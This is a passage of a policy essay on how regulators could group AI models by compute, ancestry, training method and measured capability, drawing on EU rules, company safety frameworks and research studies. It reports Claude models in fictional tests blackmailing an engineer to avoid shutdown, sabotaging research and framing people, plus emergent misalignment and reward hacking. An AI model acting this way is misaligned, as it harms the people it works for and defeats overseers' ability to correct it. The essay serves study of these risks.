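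California's law combines the two approaches, using compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Revenue is a reasonable basis for dividing the burden, but it has no bearing on hazard. If two companies release equally capable models and one earns $400 million a year while the other earns $600 million, only the second must publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe.

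## Sorting AI models by training method and ancestry

Many developers fine-tune a copy of an existing base model instead of building one from scratch. If hazards passed reliably from a base model to its descendants, a regulator could test the base thoroughly once and apply the results to the whole family. A regulator might also be able to apply results across models trained the same way, if they all developed the same behaviors. Either approach requires a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one, which in Europe depends partly on who made the change.

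### When a changed model becomes a new one

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) defines a model as starting with its first large training run and including everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, or merging the weights of several models, make it hard to separate one model from the next.

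A single model can therefore change a great deal. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 39% and R1 80% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. Under the Commission's approach, the two would presumably count as one model at two stages of development.

If somebody else changes the model, the Commission considers whether the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rule of thumb is based on compute. An outsider becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. An outsider who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead:

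| Original model | Its training compute | Modification that creates a new provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Over 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| A model with systemic risk | Unknown | Over 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Another general-purpose model | Unknown | Over 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much compute in a model with ten times the parameters, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. With a relative threshold, the parameter count cancels out, and the rule covers anyone who trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens.

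The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule forward-looking. Its FAQ adds that a modifier who reaches the threshold must document only the modification and the new training data. The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. Its reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. But a small change can also have effects the developer could not foresee, and the one-third rule would not cover it.

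The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), it is still unclear how much a model must be changed to count as a new general-purpose model, and whether some modified models escape regulation altogether.

Regulators could also look at behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how to measure the change in a model after someone modifies it. An assessor can compare the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or use proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. Comparing behaviour gives better evidence, but it means testing the modified model to find out whether it needs testing. This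 could still be worthwhile if the comparison takes much less work than a full safety evaluation.

### Many versions under one name

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also defines "model" broadly. One model can have versions fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or protected by different safeguards. When a developer assesses systemic risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. But when a developer compares two models, the word means a single version of each.

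A developer should consider the whole family of models when asking what harm a release could lead to. But a comparison between two families would be of little use if the developer could pick the best-behaved member of each.

Two versions of the same model can still need separate assessments. Under the Code, a developer must update its safety report if further training, new tools or more compute at inference materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the change was deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a set amount of extra training. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a change matters, which is practical but leaves room for mistakes and wishful thinking.

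The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Those last three have published the weights of models that many other developers modify, so some of the largest families of AI models descend from models whose developers are not on the list.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests assessing the training recipe instead of a single trained model. If a company retrains a system regularly, each run produces a slightly different model, and tests of one saved copy don't describe the next. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect, and the paper interprets that accuracy as a property of the recipe.

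Similarly, when the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer can then retrain the device's software without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria agreed in advance. The approval covers a class of future versions, but the manufacturer still has to check each one. For the recipes in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, even a full audit takes only minutes to hours of computing, so repeating it is practical for anyone with access to the model.

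### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other came from HELM, a Stanford project, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

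| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models have one architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

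Architecture is a partial proxy for ancestry here, because models fine-tuned from one base normally share its architecture, although unrelated models can share it too. Among the Hugging Face models, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures would choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with about 54% for two that share both. Ancestry therefore seems to matter, but most of the agreement is also present between models that share neither company nor architecture.

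On HELM, high accuracy increased agreement between models about six times as much as coming from the same company did. The best models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and even unrelated models could then agree more often than they would by guessing at random. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and coming from the same company had no clear effect on agreement.

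Some individual pairs were much closer. Two Llama models, one of which can process images, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If the two models are related, a regulator who relied on declared ancestry could miss it, but comparing their answers would give the regulator a reason to check.

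Shared mistakes can also distort safety tests, because evaluators often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

These results concern exam questions and CVs, so they don't show that related models share dangerous abilities or bad intentions. They do support a modest use of grouping. When testers find a weakness in one model, they should look for it in related models and in unrelated models of similar accuracy.

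### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it produce sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes began to favour the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. The researchers called this *subliminal learning* and found that it happened only when teacher and student had the same base model.

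In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated how the transfer works. The teacher produced 10,000 sequences, and the researchers removed those containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. After training the student, they asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

The researchers trained the students mostly with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how much it can learn. In one set of experiments, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student was a Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the proportion peaked at 50% at rank 32 and fell to 10% at rank 512. When the researchers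 trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared.

The effect also depended on the short instructions that accompany each conversation. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers when these instructions identified it as ChatGPT during both training and testing. When the researchers trained it with those instructions but tested it with the usual ones, which identify it as Qwen, the figure never exceeded 1%.

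Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. They found it in Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen but not in Llama 3.1, so sharing a base model is not enough to produce it. But their explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Nief and colleagues cite a hypothesis that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Models with different bases would have different links, which would explain why a common base matters.

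Subliminal learning is a reason to check ancestry before training one model on another's output, but it doesn't show that related models have the same traits to begin with. In toxicological terms, a shared base model is more like a route of exposure than a hazard. The experiments with standing instructions also suggest that testers may miss a trait, because a model may seem free of it under one set of instructions and show it strongly under another.

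### How little training can change a model's behaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, even ones as ordinary as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on a narrow task leads to broad misbehaviour. The effect was stronger in some models than in others.

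In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much of this comes from the original model and how much from the new data. They mainly used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on datasets that included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad car maintenance advice. They asked the models up to 1,414 questions, 50 or 100 times each, and had other AI models score the answers for harm.

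The damage from narrow fine-tuning was uneven, with average harmlessness scores in one comparison ranging from 73 for some questions to 99 for others. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with those of the pre-trained base model and found an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, which accounts for about 9% of the variation (0.3²). Measurements of the models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

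The original model therefore offers some clues about which answers will go wrong, but it does not determine the outcome, since different datasets caused noticeably different damage to the same model. Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules to teach the model the narrow lesson without the broad side effect, but none worked.

Someone who modifies a model can cause misalignment without bad intentions. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions that people had written on a public website. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. The study used only LoRA and a few models, so the size of the effect may differ with other fine-tuning methods or models.

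This kind of fine-tuning is far too small for the one-third rule. Suppose someone trains a 32-billion-parameter model once on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. The formula from the previous section gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Even the lowest of the Commission's thresholds for modifications, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about 35,000 times higher. Whoever made the change would have no duties as the provider of a new model, however badly the model behaved. Lowering the threshold to cover such changes would also regulate almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, most of whom do nothing dangerous. Compute is a very poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed, though it is probably a reasonable guide to how much the model could have learned.

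### Reasoning, distillation and alignment training

A regulator could instead group models by how developers trained them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for instance, can greatly increase capability. DeepSeek said the additional training for R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3. If cost is a rough guide to compute, an outsider could have used the same method to double V3's score on the AIME and stayed well below the one-third threshold.

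Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning also helps testers decide what to look for. This method rewards success, so a model may learn to cheat if the tasks allow it, a problem known as reward hacking. Whether it does depends on the tasks and rewards, which testers can't tell from the name of the method.

Distillation complicates ancestry because it gives a model two parents. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on output from its own R1 model, and the resulting model scored 73% on the AIME, a math competition. Much of its mathematical skill came from R1, although its weights descend from Qwen. A regulator who classified it only by its base model would group it with much weaker models.

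Alignment training is meant to make a model behave well. The best evidence on how far its effects extend comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They work at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

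| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

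A regulator might reasonably describe the training behind the 15% and 3% results the same way, because both sets of examples showed an AI resisting temptation. The difference was whether the AI gave good reasons. Results from the advice examples depended just as much on detail. Those examples worked well only because Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

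Training on situations similar to these tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate, broader audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice examples, which resembled the tests much less, produced the best results in the broader audit.

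Some methods had longer-lasting effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, they trained four versions of a smaller model, then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. The versions first trained on the constitution kept their advantage.

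These experiments used Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies might get different results. They also don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encourage it. Some of the methods they tried generalised and others did not, so a regulator can't assume that a model's alignment training used one that does.

The same alignment training can also have different results in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if those documents differed. A common final stage of training therefore doesn't ensure common behaviour, just as emergent misalignment shows that a common base doesn't. A class based on training would have to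 specify the base, every later stage and the data, which might leave only one model in the class.

### Which hazards run in families

A model's ancestry is more useful for predicting what it can do than what it tends to do. If a base model contains enough knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator should assume that its fine-tuned versions do too, even if they normally refuse. Safety training may not remove that knowledge, and further fine-tuning may weaken the refusals.

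A developer can therefore test the most capable version with the fewest safeguards and apply the result to the rest of the family. The Code encourages this by requiring evaluators to have access to such a version. It also requires them to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's capabilities, which can include fine-tuning it. Testing the most capable version serves the same purpose as testing the most toxic nanoform in a set.

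It is riskier to assume that a descendant lacks a capability because its base model did. This may be reasonable after a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data, but not after reinforcement learning for reasoning or distillation from a stronger model. New tools can also make an old model more capable. In these cases, someone should test the changed version for that capability.

Ancestry can suggest which propensities to test a model for, but it cannot replace the tests. If a base model tends to deceive its users, its descendants may do so too, but a base model's good behaviour is weak evidence that a descendant will behave well after even a few million tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes a well-tested model on customer-service conversations can fairly assume that the new version knows little more about viruses than the original, but it still needs to check whether the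 new version lies to customers.

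## Sorting AI models by what they can do

A model's capabilities are more closely connected to the harm it might cause than its training compute or ancestry are. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks can give it hacking problems and count how many it solves. But that count is a test result, like a nanomaterial's effect on macrophages, so someone has to test every model before classifying it. Sorting models by capability therefore saves work only if quick tests predict the results of longer ones.

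Some tests take much more work than others. A computer can give a model thousands of exam questions and grade the answers automatically. By contrast, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and gave it five tasks. METR examined only one endpoint, whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to determine whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's safety thresholds.

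### A few factors behind many benchmarks

People who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry, so a test of one partly predicts the other. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar pattern in AI. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few combined ones.

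The first combined score, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second score, which emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third, mainly for programming, raised the total to about 97%. Three numbers could therefore summarise a model's benchmark results.

Ruan and colleagues used these numbers to predict how well a model would do on a harder task:

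success rate ≈ σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three combined scores. The β values show how much each score matters for the task, and α is higher for easier tasks. The function σ turns any number into a success rate between 0 and 1. If the sum in brackets rises from −4 to −2, the success rate rises only from 2% to 12%, but an equal increase from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even if the underlying scores are improving steadily.

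To test the method, the researchers fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 models trained with more compute. They tried it on tasks, such as unscrambling words, where other researchers had described the ability as appearing suddenly. The three scores predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did. The team also published predictions for future models in May 2024, and these held up well when checked that September against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

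Another experiment is more relevant to safety because it used cheap tests to predict the results of expensive ones, which measured how well models work as agents on tasks that take many steps. The researchers fitted the formula to all but the best models, then accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 on two collections of agent tasks and Claude 2 on one. These are only three predictions, and the models are now several generations old.

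Ruan and colleagues also found that, for school mathematics problems, they could fit the formula nearly as well with 12 carefully chosen models as with all 47. If this also held for dangerous abilities, a regulator could run an expensive test on a dozen models and estimate the results for the rest.

A dangerous skill could be in the 3% of variation that the three scores miss, or the benchmarks might not test for it at all. A biology model such as Evo 2, for example, would do badly on every benchmark in the study.

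The factors also depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which one factor accounted for 85% of the variation, and another, using different benchmarks, in which three factors accounted for 82%. If a regulator based its classes on such factors, adding new models to the data could move an old model into a different class even though that model had not changed.

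### Rating questions and models on the same scales

A later method avoids this problem by defining the abilities in advance. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) created 18 scales that rate how demanding a question is. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

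The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample of questions and discussed their ratings until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

A tester then runs a model on all the questions and finds its ability on each scale, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers used only questions that demanded at least as much of that knowledge as of anything else. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on this scale and answered 62% of these questions correctly. If a tester added many more of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

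The 18 abilities form the model's capability profile, which testers can compare with the demands of a new task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a small program on each model's record of right and wrong answers, using the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. Training took about four seconds.

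They tried this on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The ranking score in the table is based on pairs of questions, one that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. It is the probability that the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions being predicted | Ranking score | Average error in the predicted success rate | False alarms if the program catches 95% of successes |
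| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From tasks the program had seen | 0.84 | 1 point | 59% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 66% |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 76% |

The last column shows what the ranking scores would mean for a safety screen. The calculation assumes that the predictions for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. If the questions were dangerous tasks, testers might want to examine closely at least 95% of those a model could do. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they would then also have to examine about three-quarters of those it couldn't do, so the screen would save only a little work.

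The method still did better than the alternatives on unfamiliar questions. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to predict the same results. It matched the method on familiar tasks, with a score of 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it also took 300 hours on one specialised chip. A model's average accuracy can't separate its likely successes from its likely failures.

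The profiles also show why one overall score can mislead. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, so small distilled models scored lower than large ones. Training a model to reason step by step improved its performance in logic and mathematics, and apparently in understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that. A small reasoning model and a large older one could therefore have the same average score but need different safety tests.

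*ADELE technical blog*, which covers the method *Nature* published in 2026, argues that all cognitive tasks share common ground and that a moderate number of basic abilities may describe it. This may be true of exam questions, but the study included few tests of agents and used only text. It also had too few hard questions. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models are much stronger. The scales can extend upwards, but someone has to write questions hard enough for the higher levels.

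Every new model still has to take the test, but it need not answer all 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles after removing redundant questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose a small sample of test questions. The method is essentially individual testing, but one test could provide evidence about many endpoints.

### The tiers that AI companies use

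AI companies already sort their models by dangerous capabilities, and they have moved away from ranking each model on a single scale. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, paired capability levels with sets of precautions called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level.

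According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped using the levels to classify models in October 2024 and applied them only to safeguards, so that it could match precautions to particular abilities. In March 2025, it observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might be able to help someone make a known weapon long before it can do the work of a research team. Toxicologists similarly learned that materials grouped for one endpoint may not belong together for another, as in the study that grouped silicas for the gut but not for the liver.

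The current policy has four thresholds:

| Endpoint | What puts a model over the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Filter dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users, keep looking for ways around the filters and guard the weights |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend at least the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early |
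| Sabotage by a misaligned AI | People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | Report on its abilities, its tendencies, the monitoring of its work and the overall risk |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Greatly strengthen security, log and analyse all critical development work and get an outside review |

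The sabotage threshold partly measures exposure. A model might cross it at a company that lets it write and review most of the code, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions.

None of the thresholds is a test score, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Since 2024, it has relied on a reasoned case about each model instead of fixed tests, which may miss new dangers or be too cautious. This approach makes it easier to use new evidence but harder for an outsider to predict or check a classification.

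The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to precautions that would keep the risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but a risk class protects the public less if the company can decide that competition prevents the ideal response.

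OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its "High" tier was for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before releasing them. Its "Critical" tier was for models that could open up new routes to severe harm, and these needed safeguards during development as well. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It now also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

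The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. If a model reached one of these levels, the company reviewed the case for its safety before releasing it.

The company tiers cover only some harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. It points out that classes based on advanced capabilities leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination, which a mediocre model can cause if enough employers or banks use it. For those harms, the EU's use-based classes are a better guide.

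### Judging whether a model can help make new weapons

Anthropic's recent assessments of biological weapons risk show how a company assigns a model to a tier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biology and chemistry tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

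The next decision was about Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes an account of an exercise in which people used the model to work on two demanding scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements.

In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other exercise. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers of little relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.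 Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2.

If all 32 participants worked for the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours, not counting the time spent grading the reports. A quick benchmark would have to predict the results of tests like this one. The headline figures were also subjective estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model, which people can easily misjudge.

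Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but he objects to the method. Each new model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough, without having said beforehand what score would count. He doubts that this process would reveal a sudden jump in advance. A threshold that people can recognise only afterwards is of limited use for choosing precautions, although a fixed score would also have problems if it measured the wrong thing.

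### Crossing a threshold without a model that crosses it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been even harder to apply. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic judged on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

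Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. The policy allows this because it counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But the threshold then classifies a company and its prospects, so nobody could use it to decide which of two models is more dangerous.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have placed Mythos 5.2 above the threshold. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold is 2, so the uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than its distance from the threshold. The estimate and the threshold may also measure different things. Anthropic warns in its policy that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends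 on inputs such as computing power.

### How the setup changes the score

A test measures a model together with its setup, including its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. These figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, and are quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

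Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A regulator with a 75% threshold would put only Fable in the higher class if it tested both models with the standard setup, but would put both there if it tested Astra with the adapted setup. Using one setup for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a determined user could do with Astra. The higher score is more informative for judging danger, because an attacker can choose the setup.

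Safeguards can also lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In toxicological terms, the two models present the same hazard but differ in exposure.

The previous pair shows how this affects benchmarks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a table in which Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

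In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. Outside testers found that its weights had not changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5 was therefore partly testing Opus 4.8. The older model also matters for security, because when Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, every successful attack worked on the model that the safeguards had switched to.

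Testers try to overcome these problems through *elicitation*, drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. They give it better instructions and tools, allow it more attempts or fine-tune it on similar tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute also sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to forecast what future models will be able to do. A later model may be able to do for anyone what a current model can do with expert help.

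A capability class should therefore specify the setup as well as the model. Nanotoxicologists similarly record the fluid in which they measured a particle. But they can choose a fluid that resembles lung fluid, while AI testers have to guess which tools people will have built by next year.

### Between a high score and real harm

Even a correct score may be weak evidence about harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that when evaluators test a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, a model's failure is good evidence of safety only if the dangerous task can't be done without the skill being tested. Evaluators who know how criminals work may be able to justify this assumption for human misuse. It is harder to justify for an AI acting on its own, which might find a method that no person would use.

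A high score on a stand-in test, such as a written biology exam, doesn't prove that an AI model is dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and a written test mostly measures knowledge.

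The trial is better evidence than asking people how much a model helped them, because it compared people who had the models with people who didn't. But it can't rule out a small benefit, and the models are more than a year old. The participants were novices, so the trial is relevant to CB-1 but not to CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. Still, an assessor who relied on written biology tests alone could easily have overestimated the danger of those models to the public.

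The opposite surprise came in cybersecurity in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Extending the earlier trend would have led people to expect a model this good at exploiting flaws only around the end of the year.

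The result also suggests that "cyber" is too broad a category for a single score. Finding flaws helps defenders repair them, while skill at exploiting them is more useful to attackers. A regulator would want to measure the two abilities separately, as toxicologists separate mesothelioma from lung cancer.

Tests also go out of date quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, and by November one had reached 100%. Once several models get everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. A harder test may be useful for only a few months.

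METR has tried to avoid this with its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours.

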